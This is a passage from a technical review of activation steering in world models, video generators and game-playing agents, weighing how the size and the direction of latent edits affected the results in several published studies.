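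Some of the blur may also come from the length of the edited state. LayerNorm gives all encoder states a similar length, and a straight line between two vectors of equal length passes through shorter ones. If the two vectors are at right angles, the midpoint is 29% shorter than either. The recurrent network receives the edited state without further normalisation, so its input would be unusually weak. The experiment did not include a control that rescales each point on the straight path to the usual length, which would separate the two explanations. This rescaling amounts to rotating one state towards the other.

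The frames also don't show whether the edit would last. Each frame is decoded from a single edited state, whereas in a rollout the model would have to continue from that state.

### What a fitted manifold requires

To fit the curve, a researcher needs labelled examples and must know how the labels relate, for example that weekdays form a cycle and ages form a sequence. So the method can't discover a concept that nobody has labelled. Oozeer and colleagues also point out that the curved path is undefined for activations off the curve.

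They tried to avoid the labels by training an encoder to place activations far apart when the model's outputs for them differ, then finding the shortest path by that measure. This method needs a list of possible answers but no label for each prompt. It scored 0.0085 on weekdays and 0.0456 on months, far better than either path in the table above. On letters and ages it did worse than both, at 0.0352 and 0.5308. It also replaced the whole activation, while the other two methods replaced 64 components, so this comparison again doesn't separate the effect of the path from the effect of the amount replaced.

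A curve describes only one property of a state. In the Mountain Car model, a linear probe recovered both velocity (R² of about 0.90) and position (about 0.95) from the encoder state. Averaging the states at each position combines cars moving at different speeds, so an edit that moves a state to a point on the curve also replaces its velocity information with an average. A surface with two coordinates could keep position and velocity separate. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted such a surface to a five-by-five grid of words that a language model had learned from its prompt, and moved along one direction of the grid with little change in the other. However, each added property needs its own labels and enough data to cover the combinations of properties.

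The fit can be poor in places even within familiar data. In the Mountain Car search, the largest errors involved positions at the wall, where the curve bends most tightly. Success on one task also doesn't guarantee success on another. On Cartpole, a similar control task, an editor based on a manifold did harm. In the language-model tests, the concept being edited was itself the answer, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether abstract traits such as sycophancy have a geometry that can be fitted in this way.

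### Limiting edits without fitting a curve

Two other methods use data about ordinary activations without requiring an ordered set of labels. The first, *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, starts with one set of activations for the desired behaviour and another for the undesired one. It steers toward nearby desired examples and away from nearby undesired ones, and uses a support gate to weaken the edit when the training examples offer little support for it.

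The gate gives every prompt a support score, which is high when the prompt's activation is close to examples from both sets. It then finds r, the share of reference prompts with better support, and multiplies the edit's strength by

g = min(1, (1 − r) / (1 − p))

where p is a threshold that the researcher chooses. If p is 0.9, a prompt with r = 0.95 gets half the usual edit, and a prompt with less support than every reference prompt gets none.

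The paper also tested a simpler gate, based on distances to the nearest undesired examples, with four methods trained to steer Llama 3.1 8B toward truthful answers. With the gate, accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K returned almost to normal, while the score for truthful and informative answers was 1.8 to 4.5 points lower than without it. The bridge method still scored 63.6%, compared with 43.0% for the unsteered model.

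Both gates protect unrelated abilities mainly by not applying the edit to unrelated prompts. The support gate checks the unedited activation at the prompt's last token and keeps the same value for the whole answer. It doesn't check whether the edited activation is still ordinary, which matters more for a researcher interpreting a state.

The second method looks for the least disruptive edit that still achieves a given amount of steering. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the damage from moving an activation h to x as

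damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of aaᵀ over ordinary activations a. A change costs more along directions in which ordinary activations are large. If their average squared value is 9 in one direction and 1 in another at right angles to it, moving one unit costs nine times as much in the first. The method fixes the activation's length and its final cosine with the steering direction, then searches among the remaining possibilities for the one with the least damage. If all directions cost the same, the answer is an ordinary rotation toward the target.

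On Qwen2.5 14B, the correlation between this damage measure and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. But the data came from two steering methods at a range of strengths, and stronger edits would raise the damage score and lower accuracy regardless of the weights in Σ. A direct comparison with rotation is more informative, and the gains there were small. Averaged over steering strengths, accuracy changed by between −0.25 and +0.33 percentage points across four models, and steering success by between −0.7 and +2.1 points.

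Minimising this kind of damage can conflict with staying on the manifold. Ordinary activations vary most along the manifold, so the formula can penalise movement along it and favour directions that ordinary inputs rarely use. That may be sensible for a developer who wants to preserve a model's other abilities, and Aparin and Gaintseva found that disturbing an activation along its main directions of variation raised perplexity most. But moving a car in a world model means changing everything that normally changes with its position. An edit that avoids those changes could produce a state in which the car has only partly moved.

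## What have size tests on world models and agents shown?

The Mountain Car experiment varied the path of an edit. Six other studies have edited world models, video models or game-playing agents at stated strengths. Two plotted behaviour against strength, and in both, success rose and then fell as strength increased, much as it does in language models. The other four either used a readout that reveals little about damage or reported only one setting. Strengths are hard to compare across the six studies because latent states come in several formats, and an edit's length means something different in each.

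### What size means in different latent states

Many recurrent world models, including Dreamer, keep their memory in a gated recurrent unit, or GRU. At each step, a GRU mixes its old memory with a new candidate:

hₜ = (1 − z) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + z ⊙ n

The candidate n comes from a tanh function, so its entries lie between −1 and 1. The gate z lies between 0 and 1, so each update is a weighted average of n and the old memory. If the memory starts at zero, its entries therefore stay between −1 and 1.

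An additive edit can push an entry of the recurrent state above 1, which no sequence of inputs could do. For example, adding 0.5 to an entry of 0.9 gives 1.4. If the gate then stayed at 0.2 and the candidate at 0.9, the entry would take eight steps to fall back below 1, which is half of Dreamer's 16-step horizon. In practice, the edit would also change the gate and the candidate, so the entry could return faster or more slowly.

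Checking the norm can miss this problem. A 64-entry GRU memory has a norm of 2.4 if every entry is 0.3, or if one entry is 2.4 and the rest are zero. The GRU can never reach the second state, because 2.4 is outside the allowed range for an entry. Clipping each entry keeps the state within that range, but ordinary inputs might still never produce it.

Dreamer's code has a different format. It consists of several variables, each of which takes one of a fixed set of classes. The network gives every class a score, or logit, applies a softmax, and draws one class per variable. Adding δ to one logit multiplies the odds of that class by e^δ:

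| Starting probability | After δ = 2 | After δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 89% |
| 50% | 88% | 99.8% |

The effect of a given δ therefore depends on the class's starting probability. As with attention scores, adding the same δ to every logit of a variable leaves its probabilities unchanged.

The sampled code contains a 1 for each chosen class and a 0 for the rest. A code with 32 variables always has length √32, or about 5.7, whether it describes a normal scene or an impossible one. Only an unusual combination of classes reveals a bad state. Sampling also makes a gradual edit all-or-nothing. At δ = 2, a class that started at 2% probability appears in full in 13% of samples and is absent from the rest. A researcher needs many samples at each strength to see a smooth curve.

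Where the edit is made also matters. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found that in DreamerV3 the class probabilities reliably carried the task information under study, but the sampled code, the most likely code and the memory did not. The rest of the model receives only the sampled code and the memory, so an edit to the probabilities can affect a rollout only through the classes the model then draws.

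Vakalis also found that a model's own predictions can be a poor reference for a natural difference. He applied the same short motor pulses to Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and to three trained copies of a world model, then compared the results after five steps. The overall change in the model's features pointed roughly the same way as the real change, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the change that concerned the robot's speed was nearly unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Five copies of a different model did not show this severe distortion. Encoded real observations are therefore a safer source of reference distances than predicted ones.

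In video generators, the total size of an edit also depends on how many tokens it changes. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, edited three diffusion models, which produce a video by removing noise step by step. One of them, Wan 2.1, represents an 81-frame clip as a grid of 21 × 30 × 52 tokens, or 32,760. If an edit adds a vector of length 1 to each token, its total length is √32,760, or about 181. A stated size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to one token or to all of them, and at how many denoising steps.

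### Shifting ball and paddle positions in IRIS

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* varied the strength of edits to IRIS, a world model that turns each Atari frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next ones with a ten-layer transformer. The paper trained linear probes for the ball and paddle positions in Breakout, scaled each probe's direction to length 1, and added α times that direction to the activations at layer 5. It measured the effect as the KL divergence between the model's token predictions before and after the edit, which is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

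The divergence rose steadily with the size of α, with a correlation of 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle's position. The paper concludes from this that the model uses the game state, but a small push in almost any direction would give a similar curve. The divergence is at its minimum when α = 0, so it first grows with α², and if the strengths are evenly spaced, the correlation between |α| and α² is also about 0.97. Testing random directions of the same length could have distinguished the two explanations, but the paper reports no such control for its edits. The divergence also measures only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

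At α = 40, the paddle edit produced a divergence of 0.033 and the ball edits about 0.002. The paper suggests that the model relies more on the paddle. But the edits may have moved the paddle and the ball by quite different distances on the screen, because a shift of α changes a probe's output by α times the length of the probe's weight vector, and that length differs between probes.

Even the paddle edit had a small effect. In the same paper, replacing the most important of the 16 tokens raised the divergence above 1, about 30 times that of the paddle edit, and changed roughly half of the predicted tokens. The sweep therefore doesn't show where the model breaks. It also measures only the next prediction, whereas Yao and colleagues studied edits that persist through a rollout.

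The paper probed a second world model, DIAMOND, but reported edits only for IRIS. DIAMOND is a diffusion model whose U-shaped network compresses the image to a narrow bottleneck and then expands it. For the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, a linear probe worked best at the bottleneck (R² of 0.81). At one later stage, the linear probe failed (−0.27) while a small neural network recovered the position well (0.91), so a straight-line edit would be hard to justify there. Editing at the bottleneck is also difficult because DIAMOND's skip connections carry unedited information around it, which could conflict with the edit.

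### Physical plausibility in VideoMAE

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) edited VideoMAE, a 12-layer network trained to fill in hidden parts of videos. Alam trained a probe to separate physically possible scenes from impossible ones, such as a ball passing through a solid object. The probe was most accurate at layer 5, where it scored 70% against 50% for guessing. Alam then added α times the probe's length-1 direction to every token, using nine values of α from −20 to 20, and measured the effect with the same probe at layer 5.

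| α | Average probability of "impossible" | Videos whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| −20, −10 or −5 | about 0 | 75% |
| 0 | 0.595 | 0% |
| 5, 10 or 20 | 1.000 | 25% |

These results follow almost entirely from the arithmetic of the probe. The probe's input is the average of the tokens, so adding αv to every token moves that average by αv. Because v is the probe's own direction, the probe's logit rises by α times the length of its weight vector. Any linear probe would respond the same way, whether or not the network used the information. The 25% and 75% are the shares of videos that the probe had classified on the other side before the edit.

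Alam also added the vector at each layer separately with α = 10. Edits at layers 0 to 5 changed the labels, but edits at layers 6 to 11 did not. Alam concludes that the physics representation is localised in the early and middle layers. But edits after layer 5 could not have changed a reading taken at layer 5, because later layers cannot affect earlier ones.

The edits at earlier layers are more informative because the network processed them before the measurement. The shift at layer 5 had a cosine of 0.72 with the probe direction after an edit at layer 4, and 0.38 after an edit at layer 0. The intervening layers preserved part of the edit and added changes in other directions.

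The strengths tested were also too coarse to give a useful dose-response curve. The response had already reached its limit at 5, the smallest strength, and the readout could not have detected damage at larger ones. VideoMAE is an encoder, so the experiment produced no frames to inspect. Alam proposes measuring the effect on its reconstructed video as future work, which would be a real test for damage.

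### Reversing a rolling ball in video generators

Kneifl and colleagues tested whether editing activations could reverse the direction of a rolling ball in videos generated by Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They used simulated clips to train a probe with a separate weight vector for each token position, then rotated each token's activation a fraction α of the way toward the vector for its position. They edited one layer during the first 10 of 40 denoising steps.

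The reported strength was 0.275 for Wan and 0.25 for each of the other models. If an activation starts at right angles to its target, a strength of 0.25 turns it by 22.5 degrees. Adding a vector at right angles to the activation would turn it equally far if the vector were 0.41 times as long as the activation.

The test used 52 random seeds for which the ball rolled left without an edit. A tracking program classified the motion in each new clip as left, right or unclear.

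| Condition | Measure | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push to the right | Ball rolls right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Prompt asks for right, no push | Ball rolls right | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Push to the left | Ball rolls right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Push to the left | Ball still rolls left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The rightward push beat the prompt in every model, and the leftward push never sent the ball right, so the direction of the edit clearly matters. In the last row, the leftward push should have kept the balls rolling left, but the motion became unclear in 23% of Wan's clips, half of CogVideoX's and 67% of Open-Sora's. Some of these balls may have left the frame too early for the tracker, which needs to follow the ball for at least 30% of the clip. In other clips, the push may have damaged the video. A sweep over α could have shown whether a weaker push reversed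 the ball with less disruption.

Kneifl and colleagues describe the effects of several strengths only for a different kind of edit, which added the same averaged direction to every token. Weak edits left the video intact but did not reverse the ball's motion, and stronger ones ruined the video before the ball reversed.

They trace the failure to averaging the edit over all tokens, since the ball covers only a small share of them. If a fraction f of the tokens carry the signal, averaging puts f times the original vector at every position, and the edit's total squared length also falls to f times its original value. In one comparison, about 3% of the squared length remained. Restoring the edit's original strength at the ball would mean multiplying the averaged vector by about 33, which would push every background token just as hard. In their videos, strong edits smeared the scene or moved the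 whole picture before they changed the ball's own motion.

### Fixed and feedback-adjusted edits in robot models

World action models predict future video frames and a robot's actions together. Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, tried to make three such models more reliable when the camera had moved, the gripper started in an unusual position, or the images contained random noise. They measured how often the robot completed a simulated task, such as putting two objects in a basket.

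Their fixed method adds a difference-of-means vector multiplied by γ. For image noise, this vector points from the noisy activations to the clean ones. They varied γ for one model, Cosmos-Policy, on five tasks with noisy images. The table shows the average and two of the tasks.

| γ | Average success | Task 6 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.6% | 37% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 36.2% | 37% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 50.8% | 57% | 27% |
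| 0.075 | 52.6% | 70% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 67.4% | 77% | 80% |
| 0.15 | 32.6% | 13% | 80% |
| 0.2, 0.25 or 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is the clearest dose-response curve in the six studies. Success more than doubled at γ = 0.1 and fell to zero at γ = 0.2. The best setting also depended on the task. At γ = 0.15, success was still 80% on task 4 but had fallen from 77% to 13% on task 6.

Edits a fifth the size of the average natural difference can destroy performance, probably because they accumulate. Cosmos-Policy has 28 transformer blocks, and the formula defines a separate vector for each one. If the method adds all 28 and they point in similar directions, the edits could total nearly three times the natural difference at a single block when γ = 0.1, and more than five times when γ = 0.2. The method also repeats the edits at several denoising steps.

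A fixed addition takes no account of how much of the feature is already present. Hong and colleagues therefore developed a feedback method, which they call WA-LQR:

1. It uses the contrasting examples to find 64 main directions at each block and denoising step, and works only within those directions.
2. It measures the current strength of the feature, β, as the activation's component along the average difference. It sets a target strength, β*, as a chosen multiple of that difference's length.
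3. It approximates how each block transforms a small change in its input. From this it calculates a gain K that balances two costs, missing the target and making large edits.
4. It applies an edit proportional to the remaining gap, K(β* − β)v, where v is the feature's direction.

Suppose a feature has strength 8, the target is 10, and the blocks themselves leave the feature unchanged. A fixed method that adds 1 at each of five blocks raises the strength to 13. A feedback method that closes half of the remaining gap at each block raises it to 9.94. If the feature started at 10, the feedback method would add nothing, while the fixed method would still add 5.

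| Model | Change | No steering | Fixed addition | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Camera angle | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy | Gripper position | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy | Image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT | Gripper position | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT | Image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA | Camera angle | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
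| LingBot-VA | Gripper position | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA | Image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

In the worst failure, fixed addition lowered LingBot-VA's success with noisy images by 21 points, which Hong and colleagues attribute to over-steering. Feedback kept success within 3 points of the unsteered score, but it didn't clearly help LingBot-VA either. Hong and colleagues had predicted this, because a simple boundary separated clean from perturbed activations well in the other two models but poorly in LingBot-VA.

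On Cosmos-Policy, fixed addition did better than feedback when the change was image noise, but worse under the other two changes. Each of these averages has a standard error of about 4 points, so differences of 9 or 10 points between the methods are only suggestive. The 67.3% for fixed addition also matches the peak of the sweep, which covered the same tasks, so it may overstate how well that strength would work on new tasks.

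The comparison does not show that feedback itself made the difference, because the two methods can add very different total amounts and the sweep over γ covered only one model and one kind of change. A smaller fixed addition might also have avoided damaging LingBot-VA. Hong and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same length.

### Editing plans in Sokoban agents

Two further studies edited agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. These agents are model-free, meaning that their training rewarded good moves and never required them to predict how the game would unfold. They resemble world models only in that their internal state contains a plan, which linear probes can read several moves ahead.

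Both agents use three layers of a convolutional LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a separate vector for each square of the board. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether the agent would later step onto a square, or push a box off it, and in which direction. They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent take the long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" at the squares on the short route, and the vector for the required direction at the start of the long route.

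For comparison, they repeated each edit with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives the share of 200 levels that the agent solved by the long route, averaged over five probes of each kind.

| Layer | Agent's path, trained | Agent's path, random | Box's path, trained | Box's path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
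| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors did better in every case, so the direction matters. But random vectors often worked too, and their success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the agent's path. Disrupting the plan for the short route may be enough to send the agent along the long one. The 56% for the box's path at layer 1 is therefore much weaker evidence than it would seem without the random control.

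These results use each probe's vector at its original length, a strength of 1. Bush and colleagues also varied the strength and edited up to three squares on the long route. Edits succeeded less often when the strength was too low or too high. Editing more squares helped at low strengths and hurt at high ones, so the total size of an edit depends on the number of squares as well as the strength. They attribute the failures at high strength to unfamiliar activations, but did not measure how unfamiliar these were.

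Repetition probably made the edits larger than their nominal strength. Bush and colleagues edited the LSTM's cell state, which updates as

cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g

where f controls how much of the old state remains and i ⊙ g is the new content. Unlike a GRU's memory, the cell state can grow beyond 1. They applied the "never" edit again at every step, so if f stayed at 0.9, the repeated additions would build up toward ten times the original vector.

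Another test in the same study is harder to explain as damage, because breaking an agent's internal state is unlikely to make it solve a puzzle it would otherwise fail. The unedited agent failed all 200 levels in this test because it pushed the nearest box onto a target where the box blocked a corridor. Writing the correct step into the agent's plan let it solve many of these levels, though how many depended on the layer edited. At layer 2, changing the agent's planned path worked well, but changing the box's planned path did no better than random vectors.

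Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used a different rule on a similar agent. They made the smallest edit that brought a probe's output up to a chosen value α. For an activation h and a probe with weight vector p, this is

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

They also set the outputs for the competing directions to zero. In this rule α is the target output, so the length of the edit varies from state to state. If p has length 2 and α is 30, raising the output from 4 requires an edit of length 13, while raising it from 28 requires one of length 1. If the output is already 30 or more, this formula leaves the activation unchanged.

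Taufeeque and colleagues searched over α for each probe and reported the best value. They counted how often the agent's action changed as intended in 24,000 cases from difficult standard levels. In the best-case column, an edit counts as successful if any of the alternative directions worked without leading to an obvious dead end.

| What the probe predicts | Best α | Average success | Best-case success |
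|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 30 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 10 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 40 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 30 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Low values of α could fail to change the action, and high values could make the agent act randomly. The best value for box directions was well above what would give high confidence on the probe. If the probe's five outputs feed a softmax and four of them are zero, a value of 6 for the fifth already gives it a probability of 99%. A probe's confidence is therefore a poor guide to how large an edit must be to change behaviour.

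The agent-direction edits worked in 90% to 99% of levels for Bush and colleagues but in only 7% of cases for Taufeeque and colleagues. The tests were too different for this gap to show that adding a scaled vector is the better rule. Bush and colleagues edited several squares throughout specially built levels in which both routes led to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square at a time in hard levels, where many alternative moves are bad. They say they needed their more precise rule to see any effect on such levels.

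They also noticed that the agent usually returned to a better plan once they stopped editing. They suggest that the unedited squares still held the old plan and contradicted the edited square. If so, changing α would not help, because a larger edit to one square would leave the contradiction in place.

### How thoroughly did the studies vary strength?

| Study | Strengths | What a strength of 1 means | Random vectors of similar length? |
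|---|---|---|---|
| *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* | Sweep, with divergences given at α = 40 | An added vector of length 1 | No |
| Alam | Nine, from −20 to 20 | An added vector of length 1 per token | No |
| Kneifl and colleagues | One per model | A full turn to the target direction | No, but a reversed push |
| Hong and colleagues | Nine, for one model and one kind of change | The average natural difference | No |
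| Bush and colleagues | Sweep over strength, layer and number of squares | The probe's own weight vector | Yes |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Search, with only the best value reported | A probe output of 1 | No |

Only Hong and colleagues express strength as a multiple of a natural difference, and only Bush and colleagues compare their edits with random ones of similar length. No study does both, so none can separate the effect of an edit's direction from the effect of making an edit several times larger than the network's ordinary changes. The published strengths also cannot serve as defaults for another model. An α of 5 saturated the probe in VideoMAE, while an α of 40 barely changed the predictions in IRIS, but these values are not directly comparable because the experiments measured different things and the networks' activations may have very different lengths.

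## When a world-model edit fails, is its size or its direction to blame?

An edit can fail because it is the wrong length or because it points the wrong way, and the model's output often can't show which. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, trained a world model called TD-MPC2 on a simulated pendulum. They edited its latent state, made the matching change in the simulator, and compared the two responses:

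error = ‖model's response − real response‖ / ‖real response‖

Across seven training settings, the average error was 1.29 to 1.61 after 10 steps and 1.73 to 2.27 after 25. A model that ignored the edit and predicted no response would have been more accurate, with an error of 1.

Suppose the model's response is s times as long as the real one and at an angle φ to it. Then

error² = 1 + s² − 2s cos φ

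An error of 2 could come from a response in exactly the right direction but three times the right size, or from one of the right size in the opposite direction. A smaller edit might fix the first problem but not the second. Francisco and colleagues did not run a comparison that separates the two. They also edited states with unusually high velocities, far from those in the training data, which could explain part of the error.

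Yao and colleagues ran the missing comparison on three world models.

### How the study worked

The models were DIAMOND, DreamerV3 (the third generation of Dreamer) and STORM, which predicts discrete codes with a transformer. Each had a separately trained copy for each of three tasks: Crafter, a survival game played on a grid of tiles; Cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole; and CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The test used 229 moments from 133 episodes and levels that played no part in fitting the edits. At each moment:

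1. The model received real frames and then made four predictions on its own.
2. The researchers edited its internal state once, during the next prediction.
3. The model made eight more predictions with no further edits.

The baseline was an unedited run with the same actions and random noise. Each predicted frame in both runs got a score from 0 to 100 for how well it matched the real frame. In Crafter, for example, the score was the percentage of tiles that were correct. The immediate gain is the edited run's improvement over the baseline in the edited frame, and the sustained gain is its average improvement across the next eight frames.

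In DreamerV3 and STORM, the edits changed the logits from which the model samples its code. In DIAMOND, they changed an activation near the end of the U-shaped network, at all three denoising steps for one frame.

The study compared a reference patch with ten fitted editors. The reference patch copies in the activation that the model computes from the real frames. A practical editor wouldn't have this information, so the patch tests whether a useful correction is possible at that place in the network. The fitted editors, which ranged from a simple average of the training corrections to the low-rank carriers of Liu and Chen, had to estimate the correction from 15 to 36 training moments per task. A cap limited each edit to the 90th percentile of the correction lengths in the training data, and validation data determined the strength below that cap.

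One of the ten editors, LoReFT, comes from *ReFT* (2024), which introduced it for adapting language models. It changes an activation h only along a few learned directions:

h ← h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are the directions, Rh gives the activation's current values along them, and Wh + b gives the new values. Yao and colleagues used four or eight directions and added a description of the desired image as an input. They trained the editor to reduce the image error in the edited frame.

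The reference patch produced a positive sustained gain in all nine combinations of model and task, and it beat the best fitted editor in eight. On DIAMOND Crafter, it gained 10.76 points, while the best of the ten fitted editors gained 0.31.

### Giving both edits the same length

To find out why the fitted edits did so much worse, Yao and colleagues kept the direction of the reference patch and rescaled it to the length of the fitted edit:

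matched patch = ‖fitted edit‖ · (reference patch / ‖reference patch‖)

The matched patch differs from the fitted edit only in direction and from the full patch only in length. The table gives LoReFT's sustained gains in points.

| Model and task | LoReFT edit | Matched patch | Full patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND Crafter | 0.18 | 0.48 | 10.76 |
| DIAMOND Cartpole | 0.32 | 1.08 | 9.01 |
| DIAMOND CoinRun | 0.39 | 2.01 | 4.14 |
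| DreamerV3 Crafter | −0.12 | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| DreamerV3 Cartpole | 3.22 | 1.18 | 0.92 |
| DreamerV3 CoinRun | 0.30 | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| STORM Crafter | −1.07 | 3.43 | 3.62 |
| STORM Cartpole | 0.59 | 10.02 | 8.90 |
| STORM CoinRun | 0.08 | 0.29 | 3.35 |

On DIAMOND Crafter, switching to the reference direction added only 0.30 points, and restoring the full length added another 10.28. Yao and colleagues conclude that the LoReFT edit was mainly too small. On STORM Cartpole, switching to the reference direction at LoReFT's own length added 10 points, so the edit was long enough but its direction was poor.

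The paper's own example of a bad direction comes from a different editor on DreamerV3 Crafter, which uses ridge regression to predict the edit as a mixture of the eight main directions in which the training corrections vary. This editor lost 0.15 points, while the reference direction still helped at the same length. But the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.48 to +0.17, and a random edit of the same length lost 0.10. So the fitted direction didn't help, but the data don't show that it did harm.

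A gap between the matched and full patches can also mean that the fitted edit was too long, as probably happened on DIAMOND CoinRun. A second version of LoReFT made edits there with an average length of 580, compared with 272 for the reference patch. The matched patches for the two versions scored exactly the same, which suggests that the first version's edits were also that long. Stretching a good correction to about twice its length thus seems to have halved its benefit. On STORM Cartpole, by contrast, the reference patch did slightly better when stretched by about 43%.

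Yao and colleagues also changed the content of the edit while keeping its average length almost the same. On DreamerV3 Crafter, they built the reference patch from real images that were eight steps old. The average length was 73.5 instead of 73.6, but the immediate gain fell from 2.71 points to −0.48, and the sustained gain fell from 1.24 to 0.42. An edit can therefore have a natural length and lead to a state the model reaches by itself, yet still make the current prediction worse.

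### Correcting only the length

The reverse control keeps the direction of the fitted edit but sets its length to that of the reference patch. Yao and colleagues ran this control on Delayed LoReFT, the second version of LoReFT. It has the same form as the first version, but they trained it to reduce the image error in the four predictions after the edit instead of in the edited frame.

| Model and task | Average length, fitted edit | Average length, reference patch | Gain at fitted length | Gain at reference length |
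|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND Crafter | 23 | 107 | 0.24 | −3.39 |
| DIAMOND Cartpole | 37 | 24 | 3.24 | 3.11 |
| DIAMOND CoinRun | 580 | 272 | −1.17 | 0.86 |
| DreamerV3 Crafter | 6 | 74 | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| DreamerV3 Cartpole | 22 | 19 | 3.46 | 3.20 |
| DreamerV3 CoinRun | 39 | 31 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| STORM Crafter | 47 | 33 | −0.60 | −0.05 |
| STORM Cartpole | 21 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| STORM CoinRun | 53 | 35 | −1.06 | −0.64 |

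The control lengthened the edit in two combinations, and both did worse. It shortened the edit in seven, of which four improved and three did slightly worse. On DreamerV3 Cartpole, the fitted edit already did better than the reference patch before its length was corrected. In every other combination, it still did worse than the patch after the correction.

These results complicate the verdict on DIAMOND Crafter, where all four combinations of direction and length are available for Delayed LoReFT:

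| | Length 23 | Length 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted direction | 0.24 | −3.39 |
| Reference direction | 0.48 | 10.76 |

The edit needed both corrections, and how much of the failure each one explains depends on which we make first. Correcting the direction first adds 0.24 points and correcting the length then adds 10.28, which makes length look responsible for almost all of the failure. Correcting the length first loses 3.63 points, and correcting the direction then adds 14.15. Calling an edit "mainly too small" therefore means that a good direction would have needed more length, not that lengthening the original edit would have helped.

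A local approximation in the study describes how the two factors combine. For an edit of small length ρ in direction d,

sustained gain ≈ ρ (b · d)

where the vector b measures how much a small change in each entry of the state affects the quality of later predictions. The direction determines whether the edit helps or harms, and the length determines by how much. The immediate gain has the same form with a different vector in place of b. Two edits of equal length can therefore rank one way on the edited frame and the other way afterwards.

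Yao and colleagues see such a reversal on STORM Cartpole. The first version of LoReFT had a better immediate gain than Delayed LoReFT (0.82 against −1.21) but a worse sustained gain (0.59 against 0.75). The difference in sustained gain, though, is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

### What a strict cap can cost

Part of the problem on DIAMOND Crafter was probably that most of the LoReFT candidates had, as a precaution, a cap only a tenth of the usual one, though an earlier configuration with the full cap was still available. The two versions' matched patches again scored the same, which suggests that both were at the same limit. Delayed LoReFT's edits averaged about a fifth of the reference patch's length, while another editor in the same combination, under the usual cap, made edits averaging 115.

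At a length of 23, even an edit in the reference direction improved later predictions by less than half a point, while the full patch improved them by more than 10 points. A researcher who tested only edits of length 23 might have concluded that this layer has little influence on later predictions. A null result from a capped edit is therefore weak evidence that a layer doesn't matter, and researchers can check whether it does by applying a reference patch at full length.

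The same cap also prevented harm, since the learned direction lost 3.39 points at full length. A strict cap hurts most when the direction is good, and researchers usually don't know in advance whether it is.

### Random edits and new episodes

Each fitted edit had a random control of the same length. Almost all the random edits changed the sustained score by less than half a point, including the very long ones on DIAMOND CoinRun. Length alone did little damage at these sizes, so when a fitted edit did serious harm, its direction must have mattered. A random edit to DIAMOND is spread over 262,144 numbers at each denoising step, and most of that change may have little effect on the image.

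The clearest case is an editor based on the manifold steering of Wurgaft and colleagues. It stored activations from 36 training moments, linked each to its nearest neighbours, and moved along the shortest path through those links toward an activation that matched the desired image. On DIAMOND Cartpole, it gained 3.83 points on the validation data but lost 2.94 on the test data (confidence interval −4.67 to −1.20). A random edit of the same length had almost no effect. This is weak evidence against following the manifold in general, because with so few stored activations the path could be a single straight segment.

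Many fitted editors performed worse on new episodes. Of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task, 68 had a lower sustained gain on test data than on validation data, and 25 went from a gain to a loss. Some decline was likely in any case, because Yao and colleagues chose the edit strengths that scored best on as few as six validation moments. In the three examples they examined in detail, an edit of the same length as the fitted one but in the reference direction still helped on the test data, so the learned directions had failed to generalise.

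Some fitted edits did clearly better than random ones. The two versions of LoReFT beat their random controls on DreamerV3 Cartpole by 2.98 and 3.36 points, and an editor that inverts a probe beat its control on STORM Crafter by 2.27.

### How one edit affects later predictions

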